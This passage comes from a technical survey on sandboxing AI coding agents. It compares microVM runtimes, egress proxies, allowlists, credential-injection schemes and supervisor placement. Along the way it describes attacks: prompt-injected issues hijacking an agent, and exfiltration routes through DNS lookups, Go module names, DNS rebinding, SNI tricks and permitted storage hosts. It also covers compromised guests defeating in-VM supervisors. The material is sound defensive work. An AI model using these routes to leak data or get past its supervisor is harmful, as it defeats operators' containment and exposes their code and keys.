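| Kata on Kubernetes | One microVM per pod, a group of containers that run together | Company's cluster | Open |

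Docker Sandboxes gives the agent administrator rights inside the microVM and a separate Docker Engine with no connection to the host's. Tests that need Docker, such as a suite that starts its database in a container, can therefore run without the socket mount that would give the agent control of the developer's machine.

The boundary has deliberate openings. By default, the agent edits the developer's real project folder, including files such as Git hooks that may later run on the host. A clone mode gives the agent a private copy and mounts the original read-only. MCP servers that the developer registers locally run on the host with the host's permissions, so a carelessly written tool can undo the isolation. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a hosted version that uses the same commands.

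The microsandbox runtime has an Apache 2.0 licence and works on macOS, Linux and Windows. Its default network rules block private addresses but allow the whole public internet, so the default setup protects the host well but does little to protect data inside the sandbox. Users can fix this by writing their own allowlist.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that in May 2026, E2B's code for self-hosting still installed a version of Firecracker that E2B had chosen 399 days earlier. That version lacked the fix for the memory-writing flaw, which Firecracker's developers had released in April. Outsiders can't check which version E2B's hosted service runs. Daytona's containers used an up-to-date runc but ran in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off most of the restrictions that make a container safe. A buyer who compared only the type of boundary would miss both faults.

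Kata suits companies that already run Kubernetes, but it needs a host that can run virtual machines. Most cloud servers are virtual machines themselves, so operators have to either nest one inside another, which is slower, or rent a whole physical machine. In November 2026, Amazon introduced another option, Nitro Sandboxes, which can give each pod a virtual machine that runs beside the customer's server rather than inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). Amazon says this gives near-native processor and memory performance. But Amazon's hypervisor, which enforces the separation, is closed source, so customers can't inspect the part they rely on most.

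gVisor's governance has become more open too. Google donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which accepted it in October 2026, as Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced the following month. It joined the foundation's "Sandbox", which is the entry level for young projects and has nothing to do with isolation. The code was already open, but a neutral foundation makes it easier for companies other than Google to share control.

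Macs have fewer open-source options. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) found only four existing open-source microVM sandboxes, including microsandbox, that run locally on macOS and offer a terminal for coding agents. All four give the agent a Linux machine, which can't build or test an iPhone app. Of the 68 agent users in his informal survey, mostly from his own networks, fewer than 40% ran their agents in any sandbox. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with his view that inconvenience keeps people from using sandboxes. Prasakis also developed one of the products he compares.

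### A supervisor that falls with the agent

An agent in a virtual machine still needs a supervisor, a program that controls which connections and files the agent may use. The supervisor may also hold the real credentials and keep the log. If it runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, hostile code that takes over the guest kernel can change the supervisor's rules, read its credentials and erase its log, even though the virtual machine still protects the host.

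*Tide* (2026) reports that hosted platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B run the agent's harness in the same microVM as its tools. An attacker who controls that microVM can bypass any check the harness performs, such as asking a person before running a risky command.

The usual remedy is to move the supervisor to the host, as Docker does with its proxy. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further by giving the microVM no network card, only a direct channel to a supervising program on the host. But an attacker who escapes the virtual machine reaches the computer where the supervisor runs. Ghosh's first version made reaching the host somewhat easier by running Firecracker without its jailer.

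*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, gives the supervisor its own virtual machine. Both this machine and the one being supervised are confidential virtual machines. A host can ordinarily read all the memory of the virtual machines it runs, but the processor and its firmware prevent this for confidential ones. They can also produce signed evidence of which software a confidential machine started with. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that containers started about as quickly in confidential virtual machines as in regular ones.

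In Airlock, the agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection. It has a virtual file system and a socket device, both of which connect only to the supervisor's machine. The two machines exchange data through memory that no other machine can read, including the host. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the request against the policy and makes the connection itself. The supervisor also holds the real keys. An agent that has taken over its own kernel can send any request, but it can't read those keys or change the policy. The prototype uses the supervisor from OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source agent runtime.

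Each side must also signal the other when data is waiting. Normally this signal goes through the host, which is slow and involves an untrusted party. The researchers changed the firmware to deliver it directly, which cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the tests ran on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board, with software standing in for the missing hardware. All the timings are therefore approximate. Socket throughput was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one virtual machine, but even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeded the speed of the board's network port. Most file operations lost at most 14% of their performance. Small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long, which would slow a test suite that uses a database.

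On 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The model accounted for most of that time in both setups. Local work alone took 33% longer, so a coding agent that mostly compiles and tests would slow down more. The baseline was already a confidential virtual machine, so these figures include only the overhead of separating the supervisor, not that of confidential computing itself.

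Airlock's guarantees exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, denial of service, mistakes in the agent's output, and misuse of remote services that the policy allows. The agent could still leak information through timing or other hidden channels. The supervisor's machine has a full Linux kernel and must process requests from a hostile neighbour, so a bug there could defeat the policy.

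### Choosing a boundary

The choice of isolation depends first on who shares the host. If other customers or unrelated teams use it, each job should have its own microVM. gVisor is a reasonable substitute where the host can't run virtual machines and the work makes few system calls. Ordinary containers are suitable only when everyone on the host could already read and change the others' work.

On a machine with one user, the choice depends on whose code runs and what else is on the machine. For an agent that runs a company's own reviewed code, a hardened container or an operating-system sandbox is usually enough, as long as someone patches the kernel promptly. Fixing the failing test is riskier because the agent installs strangers' packages, and an issue written by a stranger can influence the commands it runs. A hardened container is still adequate for this job on a disposable build machine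 that contains only the project. On a laptop with email, SSH keys and other employers' code, the job should run in a microVM, especially if the tests need Docker.

Protection also depends on what the agent can reach through the boundary. A microVM protects very little if the developer's home directory is mounted inside it or if it holds a token for the whole company. It is safer to mount only the project and to keep the supervisor, its keys and its logs outside the agent's machine. If the keys must stay secret even when the host is compromised, the supervisor needs its own confidential virtual machine, but Airlock is still a research prototype and a team would have to build much of that arrangement itself.

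## Outbound proxies that decide where an agent may connect

A supervisor outside the agent's machine can control only the connections that pass through it. It controls them with an outbound proxy and an allowlist. If the project is in Python and the harness runs outside the sandbox, the allowlist for the failing test needs only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the two hosts that serve Python packages.

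### Closing the direct route

The usual way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to set an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Most programs use this setting, but nothing forces them to. Hostile code can bypass the proxy by clearing the variable or connecting directly to the attacker's server, so the operator has to make sure that the proxy is the only route out.

Network rules can force an agent's traffic through a proxy. agentcage, an experimental open-source tool that no security professional has audited, puts the agent's container on an internal network with no gateway to the internet. The proxy's container joins both that network and an external one. The agent still gets the proxy environment variables, but a program that ignores them can't reach the internet directly. On Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy (an object that lists the connections a workload may make) has the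 same effect if the cluster's network plugin enforces it. Some plugins don't, and Kubernetes accepts the object anyway, so NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* tells operators to verify enforcement.

Another method is to intercept the system calls that programs use to open connections. Besides refusing a system call, seccomp can pause it and hand it to another process. OpenShell, Nvidia's agent runtime, uses this to catch every TCP connection and name lookup that the agent attempts. This works even for programs that don't support proxies, which avoids a common cause of broken builds. If a sandbox relies on proxy environment variables and blocks all other traffic, a Java client or `ssh` that ignores the variables can't connect.

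The strictest option is to give the sandbox no network card, as Ghosh does in Tracekit Box. A small forwarder inside the guest accepts web requests and passes them over the guest's direct channel to a proxy on the host. Even an agent that takes over the guest's kernel has no network card it could use to build another route. But `ssh` and anything based on UDP, such as clock synchronisation, don't work.

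### One package download, check by check

Suppose the failing test needs a missing library and the agent runs `pip install requests`. Ghosh describes the order in which Tracekit Box's proxy checks each connection. The proxy would check the connection that fetches the package file as follows.

1. `pip` asks the forwarder for a tunnel to `files.pythonhosted.org` on port 443, and the forwarder passes the request to the proxy.
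2. The proxy finds that name on the allowlist, because the operator started the box with a preset called `pypi`.
3. The proxy looks up the name's IP address on the host.
4. It checks the address against a list of forbidden ranges.
5. A separate program, the signer, applies its own policy to the request and records its decision.
6. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup.
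7. It reads the first message of the encrypted connection and confirms that the site named there is `files.pythonhosted.org`.
8. It relays the traffic, and the signer adds the outcome to the log entry.

The host does the lookup because a lookup itself sends data out. If the agent could resolve a name such as `stolen-token.attacker.example`, the query would carry the token to the attacker's name server even if the proxy then refused the connection.

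The address check blocks permitted names that resolve to internal addresses. Whoever controls a domain can point it to a database on the company's network, or to 169.254.169.254, where cloud servers fetch their own credentials. Box refuses private addresses, metadata addresses and the host's own addresses, even for names on the allowlist. Connecting to the checked address blocks a variant called DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's name server returns a harmless address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second.

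The last check uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. Because one server may host many sites, a client starts a TLS connection by naming the site it wants, normally in plain text. Without this check, an agent could request a tunnel to a permitted site and then ask the same server for a different one. Box also refuses connections that encrypt this first message, which can break Chromium-based browsers.

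When Box doesn't decrypt the rest of a connection, it can't check whether the web request inside names the same site. Some servers go by the name in the request, so a server that tolerates a mismatch could still pass the agent on to another site.

If a destination isn't on the list, the signer must first allow the connection, which then waits up to two minutes for a person on the host machine to approve it. If nobody answers, the connection fails. The proxy doesn't look up the destination's name until it has both approvals. A box can have at most 16 requests waiting and can open at most 30 a minute, so an agent can't flood the person with requests.

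### What the tests of Tracekit Box covered

In October 2026, Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks against the real system on a GitHub-hosted machine, and all passed. Four of them tested the network. The guest's only network interface was loopback. `pip install requests` succeeded through the `pypi` preset. A request to `example.com`, which was not on the list, waited for approval and failed when none came. The proxy refused a request to the metadata address outright.

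Each check tried one typical case, but an IP address can be written in many ways. To cover these variations, Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets, programs that feed malformed input to the code that reads data from the guest. One generates opening TLS messages and reads each in three ways, to check that a message the proxy accepts can't also be read as naming a second site.

Fuzzing found nine faults, six of them in the proxy. All have since been fixed. The most serious affected requests to a site for which the proxy holds a real key. If the agent put another site's full address in such a request, Go's standard web library read that address as having no host. The proxy's check passed the request, and the proxy forwarded it with the real key attached. A server that routed requests by the full address could have sent the key to the other site, while the log showed only the permitted one. Another fault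 let through certain addresses that the operator had blocked as part of a larger range.

In a recorded demonstration, all 39 connections that reached the signer triggered the same two warnings under its default rules, so a reviewer could not have used those warnings to pick out the connection to `example.com`.

The checks were scripted attacks on known weak points. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in a sandbox and told it to escape. Ghosh also did not measure how much the proxy slows connections. He notes that on rented cloud servers, the provider often translates the public address outside the machine, so the proxy doesn't recognise it as the host's own. A sandbox with permission to reach that address could then contact services on its own host, so operators have to block the address by hand.

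### The parts of OpenShell

OpenShell divides the same work among four main parts. Abdollahi and colleagues, whose Airlock design builds on OpenShell, call the part that sits beside the agent the broker. Nvidia's documentation calls it simply the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the path of a request, which for the package download works out like this:

| Part | What it does for the download |
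|---|---|
| Gateway | Creates the sandbox at the user's request and sends the policy that permits the download to the supervisor |
| Compute driver | Starts the agent's environment and the supervisor separately, and blocks every network path between the agent and the outside except the channel to the supervisor |
| Broker | Runs the agent as its child process, catches `pip`'s attempt to connect, identifies the program and forwards the request |
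| Supervisor | Checks the request against the policy, looks up the address, opens the real connection and relays the file |

The broker runs on the agent's side of the boundary, so it makes no policy decisions and holds no real keys. It starts the agent only after the supervisor has confirmed that the network block is in place. If the supervisor disconnects, the broker freezes the agent, and the workload stops permanently unless a supervisor reconnects in time.

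The compute driver implements the block using the platform's features. It turns off networking for the agent's container under Docker or Podman, applies a NetworkPolicy on Kubernetes, and gives a virtual machine no network device.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier, weaker design in which a supervisor ran inside every sandbox. Red Hat (2026) pointed out in July that a kernel flaw would defeat it, since the agent and the proxy shared one kernel. The 0.1 releases added isolation features, and the supervisor now runs outside the sandbox. Under Docker, however, its container shares the host's kernel with the agent's container, so a flaw like Copy Fail could still undermine it.

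OpenShell's rules also specify which programs may connect to a host. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* shows a rule that lets only the package installers `pip` and `uv` reach the two Python hosts. If an injected command uses `curl` to contact the same hosts, the supervisor blocks the connection. OpenShell also records a fingerprint of each permitted program when it first runs, and denies access if the program's file later changes.

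Rules that limit a route to certain programs reduce accidental use, but hostile code can often connect through a permitted program. A rule can also match a program's ancestors, so a package's installation script may inherit the access of the installer that started it. `pip` is usually a script that runs inside the Python interpreter, so a team may have to name Python itself in its rule, which would cover any Python program the agent writes.

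OpenShell is more flexible than Tracekit Box about internal services. If the operator lists an exact hostname, that name may resolve to a private address, but never to a loopback or metadata address. A company that hosts its own package index on an internal network needs this. OpenShell immediately blocks a connection to an unlisted host and shows the request to the operator. An approval lasts until someone deletes the sandbox, so the agent can keep using a host that was approved for one download. NVIDIA recommends reviewing each request carefully for this reason.

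### Filtering by address, by name or by request

Standard Kubernetes policies identify outside hosts by IP address. Podala Narasimha considers this insufficient for agents because the addresses of external services change. A package index is also likely to be served through a content delivery network, which hosts many customers' sites on the same machines. A rule that allows the index's address would then also allow some of those other sites.

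Cilium, an open-source network plugin for Kubernetes, lets operators write rules with domain names instead of addresses. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, a proxy on each machine reads the answers to name lookups and creates rules for the addresses of each permitted name. Operators no longer have to track address changes, but the resulting rules have "all limitations" of rules based on addresses, including shared addresses. If the proxy goes down, name lookups fail for every workload on that machine, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Challenges with implementing in-kernel FQDN policies using eBPF* (2025).

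Checking the site name in the TLS connection narrows the rule further, which is useful because different sites can share an address, the reason given in comments in microsandbox's source code. The name check isn't enough by itself, because the client supplies the name. An agent could connect to an attacker's server and give the name `pypi.org`. *TLS Server Name Indication (SNI)*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, warns that matching the name doesn't show that the server's certificate is valid for it. The rule therefore has to require both a matching name and an address from a lookup that the agent can't influence.

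Even then, the proxy can identify only which site the agent contacted. It has to decrypt the connection and read the request to tell a download from an upload.

### Whether to decrypt

A decrypting proxy creates its own certificate authority, and the operator adds it to the sandbox's trusted list so that programs there accept the website certificates it signs. When `pip` connects to `pypi.org`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name signed by its own authority, reads the request, and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

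The proxy can then apply rules to the method and path of each request. It can allow reads from a service but block changes, add a real key the agent never sees, and log every page the agent requests. It can also check that the site named inside the request is the one it approved, which closes the gap the TLS name check leaves. OpenShell decrypts by default and makes this check even where the operator has written no request rules.

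agentcage goes further and examines the content. It looks for text shaped like known kinds of key, and for data so random that it is probably encrypted or compressed. That may catch a careless leak. An attacker who controls the agent can have it rewrite the data as ordinary sentences, so content scanning is a poor substitute for a short allowlist.

The main objection is that the proxy then holds all the agent's traffic in readable form, including private source code and, if the harness runs in the sandbox, every exchange with the model. Anyone who breaks into the proxy gets all of it, plus a signing key they can use to impersonate websites to the agent.

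Certificates also cause practical trouble. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* documents the problems for Hawk, the platform on which METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs its evaluations:

- Browsers keep their own list of trusted authorities, so they reject the proxy's certificates.
- Some programs accept only one particular certificate for a site, and some sites require a certificate from the client. Neither works through the proxy.
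- The proxy rejects sites whose certificates come from a company's private authority, even if the sandbox trusts that authority.
- It speaks only HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web protocol, and doesn't carry WebSockets or gRPC, two common ways for programs to exchange data continuously.

An agent that encounters one of these errors may waste time trying to fix it or turn off certificate checks in the project's own code. If a reviewer misses that change, it reaches production.

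Decryption also adds code that has to handle hostile input correctly. The fault in Tracekit Box that could have sent a key to the wrong site existed only because the proxy read and rewrote requests instead of relaying them encrypted.

By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a key, and its certificate authority can sign only for those hosts. Operators can also set it to decrypt all connections. OpenShell decrypts all connections by default and lets operators exempt a host. Tracekit Box's default seems better for most coding work, because it limits what the proxy can expose while keeping the rules where they are most needed.

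Whether a proxy needs to decrypt traffic to block package publishing depends on the package index. Python developers upload packages to a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`, so an allowlist with only the two download hosts prevents publishing. The npm registry for JavaScript uses the same hostname for uploads and downloads, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and filter individual requests to allow downloads but block uploads.

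Such a rule also has to be switched on. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell's request rules start in `audit` mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. This default is sensible for finding out what a project needs, but a rule against uploads won't block them until the operator sets `enforcement: enforce`.

### Hawk's network modes as a graded policy

Hawk has a range of settings, and each evaluation gets only the access someone grants it. The last three settings below apply to sandboxes that run in Kata microVMs.

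| Setting | What the sandbox can reach | How Hawk enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | Nothing, including its own neighbouring services | Cilium policy |
| No setting | Name lookups within the cluster and the task's other services | Cilium policy |
| `lockdown` | Named hosts only | No network card; a proxy outside the virtual machine |
| `peer` | Named hosts and the task's other services | The same proxy, plus a card that reaches only those services |
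| `open` | Whatever the task's rules allow, up to the whole internet | An ordinary card; Cilium checks site names |

A separate setting determines who may grant access. At the `standard` level, the file that defines the task decides. At `strict`, the person who launches the evaluation lists the hosts, and if that list is empty, METR's platform refuses any task that asks for internet access. This matters if tasks come from many authors, since one careless line in a task file could otherwise give open internet access to a model that is practising cyberattacks.

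For the failing test, `strict` with the two Python hosts would be enough. On installations that use Hawk's decrypting proxy, the proxy allows only read requests to listed hosts, with at most one byte of content. It makes an exception for the requests that `git clone` and `git fetch` send to GitHub and two similar sites. The agent can therefore copy the project but can't push its fix, which has to leave the sandbox another way.

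Listing exact hostnames takes some effort. Permitting `hf.co`, a short address for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, doesn't permit the two other hosts that serve its files, so downloads fail until someone finds and adds them. At `strict`, Hawk refuses wildcards such as `*.example.com`. Permitting everything with a single `*` removes the proxy on most types of sandbox, so the operator loses the detailed request log and the limits on methods when the agent has the widest access.

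Hawk doesn't yet test a sandbox for escape routes before a run. METR recommends generating and reading the final settings before a sensitive evaluation to confirm that they list only the intended hosts.

### What an allowlist cannot judge

An allowlist controls which destinations an agent can contact, but not what it sends them. NVIDIA describes every permitted destination as a possible leak, since the agent can send it files, keys or conversation history. Allowing only read requests gives limited protection, because the agent can still put stolen data in the path or headers.

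Some permitted hosts store what they receive. An attacker could post an issue containing the key to their own account on one of these hosts, with instructions for the agent to save the project's private files there. All the traffic would go to a permitted host. METR notes that its rules control the path of a request but not whose account the request uses.

Other hosts fetch content for anyone who requests it. Programmers using the Go language usually download libraries through `proxy.golang.org`, which retrieves code from the location given in the library's name. An agent could request a library named `attacker.example/` followed by encoded data. The allowlist would permit the connection, and the Go service would then contact the attacker's server and send it the name, including the data. According to Ghosh, whose `go-proxy` preset includes this host, the only fix is a smaller allowlist.

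A company can shorten the list by running its own package index and permitting connections only to that. The index has to hold a fixed set of chosen packages, because one that fetches missing packages from the internet on request can relay data in the same way as the Go service.

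## Keeping keys and tokens out of the agent's reach

To open a pull request, the agent in the failing-test job needs GitHub on its allowlist and a repository token. If the agent can read the token, an injected instruction can make it post the token in a public issue, and the allowlist will permit the request.

Agents can usually read the keys and tokens they use. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the dominant practice as exposing secrets through environment variables, local files or forwarded sockets, which lets an agent reveal a key as well as use it. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks tell developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables. The audit reported in *Caging the Agents* found keys in shell start-up files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

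Every program the agent starts normally inherits the agent's environment variables, so a hostile package can read any token stored there with one line of code. Mounting the project read-only doesn't protect keys in its files, because the agent can still read them. Anthropic lists places where credentials are usually stored, including `.env`, `.npmrc` and `~/.git-credentials`. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* points out that Claude Code's sandbox passes on the whole environment by default. To prevent this, users have to turn on a setting that either denies access to chosen credentials or masks them.

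### The repository token, step by step

Masking relies on credential injection, in which the outbound proxy adds the real key to a request after it has left the sandbox. Ghosh documents the steps in most detail. In Tracekit Box, the repository token would go through these:

1. The operator starts the box with `--secret GH=env:GH_TOKEN@api.github.com`. The real token stays on the host, and the proxy may use it only for that exact host and in one header, `Authorization` by default.
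2. Before the virtual machine starts, Box searches the project's files, the environment and the command line for the token, and refuses to continue if it finds it. It also leaves `.env` files, private keys and similar files out of the agent's copy of the project.
3. The agent receives a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 characters, and uses it like a normal token.
4. When the agent asks GitHub to open a pull request, the proxy decrypts the request, checks the host and the header, and replaces the placeholder with the token. It logs the secret's name and the host, but not the value.
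5. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request. It also blocks the real token there, including in encodings such as base64.
6. The proxy removes any copy of the token from GitHub's reply before the agent sees it.

The proxy checks the destination host before filling in the real token, so the agent cannot expose the token by sending the placeholder to an attacker's server. This works only if the operator lists the permitted hosts. In Daytona's sandboxes, a secret with no such list works for every host.

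Matching the header matters because a proxy that replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request could publish the real token. The agent would only have to write the placeholder in a public GitHub comment. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described replacement anywhere in the request for custom secrets, but Docker now limits it to chosen headers.

The last step is necessary because some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages. To search replies reliably, Tracekit Box requests them uncompressed from hosts that receive a key, and refuses WebSocket connections and partial downloads. The search can still miss a key in an unexpected form. Docker gives the example of a service that splits the key across separate fields.

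### Docker Sandboxes, OpenShell and Tracekit Box

| | Docker Sandboxes | OpenShell | Tracekit Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A marker such as `proxy-managed`, or a generated placeholder | A placeholder | A placeholder |
| Where the proxy puts the key | Chosen headers, on HTTPS requests to listed domains | Headers, query values and URL paths at a listed host, port and path; request bodies if the operator allows it | One header, at exact hosts |
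| Placeholder sent to the wrong host | Leaves unchanged, but is useless there | Proxy refuses the request | Proxy refuses the request if it decrypts the connection |
| Key repeated in a reply | Masked for custom secrets only | Reaches the agent | Removed |

OpenShell is the most flexible of the three, which helps with services that expect a key in the web address. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the network policy must allow the program and destination, and the credential's own list must separately include the destination. But OpenShell doesn't alter replies, so if a service repeats the address it received, the agent would see the real key.

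Tracekit Box has the narrowest rule and the most thorough filtering of replies, but it doesn't work with APIs that require the key outside a header. Docker's built-in services are the easiest to set up, and its GitHub service covers six domains. Docker documents some exceptions: a kit (an add-on package for a sandbox) can be set up to receive real OAuth sign-in tokens, and the proxy adds no keys to unencrypted HTTP requests.

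Ghosh's comparison table says that E2B, microsandbox, OpenShell and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime don't keep keys out of the sandbox. Current documentation contradicts this for all four:

- **OpenShell** gives the agent placeholders, and Abdollahi and colleagues likewise describe its supervisor as the part that injects credentials.
- **E2B** adds stored secrets in a proxy outside the sandbox, according to E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests*.
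- **microsandbox** replaces a placeholder only on requests to permitted hosts, and microsandbox's *Secrets* uses a GitHub token as its example.
- **sandbox-runtime** has a credential mask, which Varlock, the maker of a competing tool, lists among the products that already add keys at the network boundary.

The table describes products "as typically deployed", which may justify its entries for products where users have to switch the feature on. It doesn't justify the entry for OpenShell, which uses placeholders for every credential an operator attaches. OpenShell began limiting where a key can go more recently. NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, whose sample logs date from May 2026, said that a credential's listed endpoints did not yet restrict which requests could receive it.

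There has been only a little testing of whether these products work as documented. A user who probed Docker Sandboxes for DZone found no key in the environment while the agent made authenticated requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 probes of a similar system sold by the researchers' own company, Corvic AI, all with the secure result. A call to GitHub succeeded although the sandbox held no token, and no key reached three services that echo back whatever they receive. A separate connection to an economic-data service failed because the system sent the key in a header and the service required it in the URL. The probes didn't cover redirects or DNS rebinding, which a determined attacker would probably try.

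### Credentials that expire

Injection hides a key from the agent, but the key may stay valid for months. Workload identity avoids long-lived keys. The platform confirms the identity of a running program, which then receives credentials that last minutes or hours.

In Kubernetes, a program can run under a service account and receive a signed token that names the account, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service meant to accept the token. Services that check the audience reject tokens meant for others, so a malicious tool server that receives an agent's token can't use it to access them. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate account for each agent and each class of tool server, and no token in sandboxes that only run generated code.

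Cloud workload identity extends this to Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The cloud provider accepts the program's Kubernetes identity and returns short-lived credentials for a role with set permissions, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud key in the cluster. The provider's audit log records which workload acted.

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs across clusters and outside Kubernetes. SPIRE, software that implements it, checks evidence about a running program, such as its machine and service account, then issues a short-lived certificate. Two programs can use their certificates to verify each other's identity when they connect, without sending a reusable secret. OpenShell supports this style of identity, according to *Steerability via constraints* (2026).

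A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen credential, but an hour is long enough to copy a repository, so it is safer to keep even temporary credentials outside the sandbox. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the gateway obtains temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud, and the proxy uses them to sign the agent's requests. The proxy can't simply inject a key, because Amazon requires a signature calculated from the key and the request. Many outside services accept only an ordinary API key, so most teams will need injection as well.

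### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf.

An agent with its own broad account can make the same mistake. An employee who can't open the payroll repository might ask the agent to summarise it, and GitHub would allow the request because it came from the agent's account. The leak that Levi reported in *GitLost* was similar, except that the person using the agent's access was an outsider who had filed an issue.

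OAuth token exchange handles the employee's case by including the user's identity in the request. Suppose Priya is allowed to change the `shop` and `payroll` repositories, while the agent is allowed to change `shop` and `website`.

1. Priya sends the agent a task, and her sign-in token goes to the gateway.
2. The gateway exchanges her token for a narrower one that names Priya as the user and the agent as the party acting for her.
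3. The tool server checks both names and permits only what both may do. The agent can change `shop`, but neither of the other two.

The tool server has to check both identities. Checking only Priya's would give the agent access to `payroll`, and checking only the agent's would give Priya access to `website`. A related Kubernetes feature, impersonation, lets an agent make a request as a particular user. By itself, it applies all of the user's permissions rather than only those the user and agent share, so Podala Narasimha adds a rule limiting which users the agent may impersonate.

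Token exchange prevents a user from gaining extra rights through the agent, but it protects less against prompt injection. If a maintainer starts the failing-test job and the agent then follows an attacker's instructions in an issue, the attacker can use any right that both the maintainer and the agent have.

### What an agent can do with a key it cannot read

An agent that can't read a key can still use it for anything the key permits. BoxLite, another sandbox product, warns users that the placeholder is "not an authorization boundary". Docker, for example, can forward the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them, into the sandbox. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can request signatures to log in as the developer on any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows.

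Hiding the key still helps, because an attacker can't use it after the job ends or from another machine. While the sandbox runs, every use of the key must go through a proxy that can log and block it. Kenney and colleagues scored the risks with and without their system, on a scale up to 25. The risk that code in the sandbox finds a key fell from 20 to 4, but the risk from a key with excessive permissions fell only to 15 from 20. These scores are the vendor's own judgements, but the difference between the two reductions is plausible, since moving a key doesn't change its permissions.

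Narrower permissions reduce that remaining risk. Suppose the company has 40 repositories and only the project with the failing test is public. A hostile issue has taken control of the agent, and the proxy hides the token completely. The agent can still use whatever access the token grants, which could be reading and writing all 40 repositories or only changing code and opening pull requests in the public one.

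| What the attacker tries | Organisation-wide token | Single-repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Read private source code | Can read all 39 private repositories | GitHub refuses |
| Publish it in a pull request on the public project | Succeeds | Has no private code to publish |
| Add a backdoor to another product | Can write to any of the 39 | GitHub refuses |
| Add a backdoor to the public project | Succeeds on any unprotected branch | Succeeds on any unprotected branch |

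The allowlist and the injection rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the token's scope. The last row remains because the agent needs that access to do its job. Preventing this kind of harm, which is done with valid credentials, requires other controls.

Teams tend to choose broader tokens because they are more convenient. In its GitHub instructions, Docker suggests reusing the token from the developer's own command-line login, which normally covers every repository the developer can change. A team can instead create a token that covers one repository and has an expiry date, but it will then have more tokens to manage.

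If a service offers only broad permissions, the proxy can narrow them. Isorun, a hosted sandbox service, gives an example of a rule that lets a GitHub key make only read requests to certain paths. Anthropic says its hosted version of Claude Code sends Git traffic through a proxy that checks the repository and branch name, which blocks a push to the wrong place even if the token would allow it. Path rules are less useful for GitHub's GraphQL interface, where every operation uses the same path, so the proxy has to interpret the contents of the request.

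The agent may not need a token to fix the failing test. Anyone can download a public repository without one, and a program outside the sandbox can submit the fix.

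## Reverse proxies and gateways in front of agents, tools and models

A program outside the sandbox that submits the agent's fix also has to decide which of the agent's requests to carry out. Engineers use reverse proxies for such decisions because a proxy that protects one known service can check who is calling and what operation they want. In an agent stack, that service may be the agent's control interface, the tools it calls or the model it runs on. The control interface needs protection first, because anyone who can use it can give the agent instructions without hiding them in a bug report.

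### Starting a job through a gateway

Suppose a maintainer starts the failing-test job from her laptop, and the sandbox runs on a company server under OpenShell. Her command goes to OpenShell's gateway, the part that creates sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication* describes what happens if the company uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signing in to many programs through one identity provider:

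1. Her command-line program opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and checks the gateway's certificate.
2. It attaches an access token, which she obtained earlier by signing in through her browser. If the token has expired, the program renews it.
3. The gateway checks the token's signature against the identity provider's published keys. It also confirms that the token comes from the right provider, names OpenShell as its audience and is still valid.
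4. The gateway reads her role from the token. Administrative operations require the administrator role, and all others require the user role.
5. The gateway creates the sandbox. A general-purpose reverse proxy such as nginx would instead forward the request to the service behind it.

The gateway skips the role check if the operator leaves both role names empty. It then accepts any valid token from the identity provider, which in some companies would let in any employee. According to NVIDIA's *Access Control*, roles limit which operations a person may perform, but not whose credentials they may use. A colleague could therefore attach the maintainer's repository token to their own sandbox. NVIDIA recommends separate gateways for people who must not share credentials.

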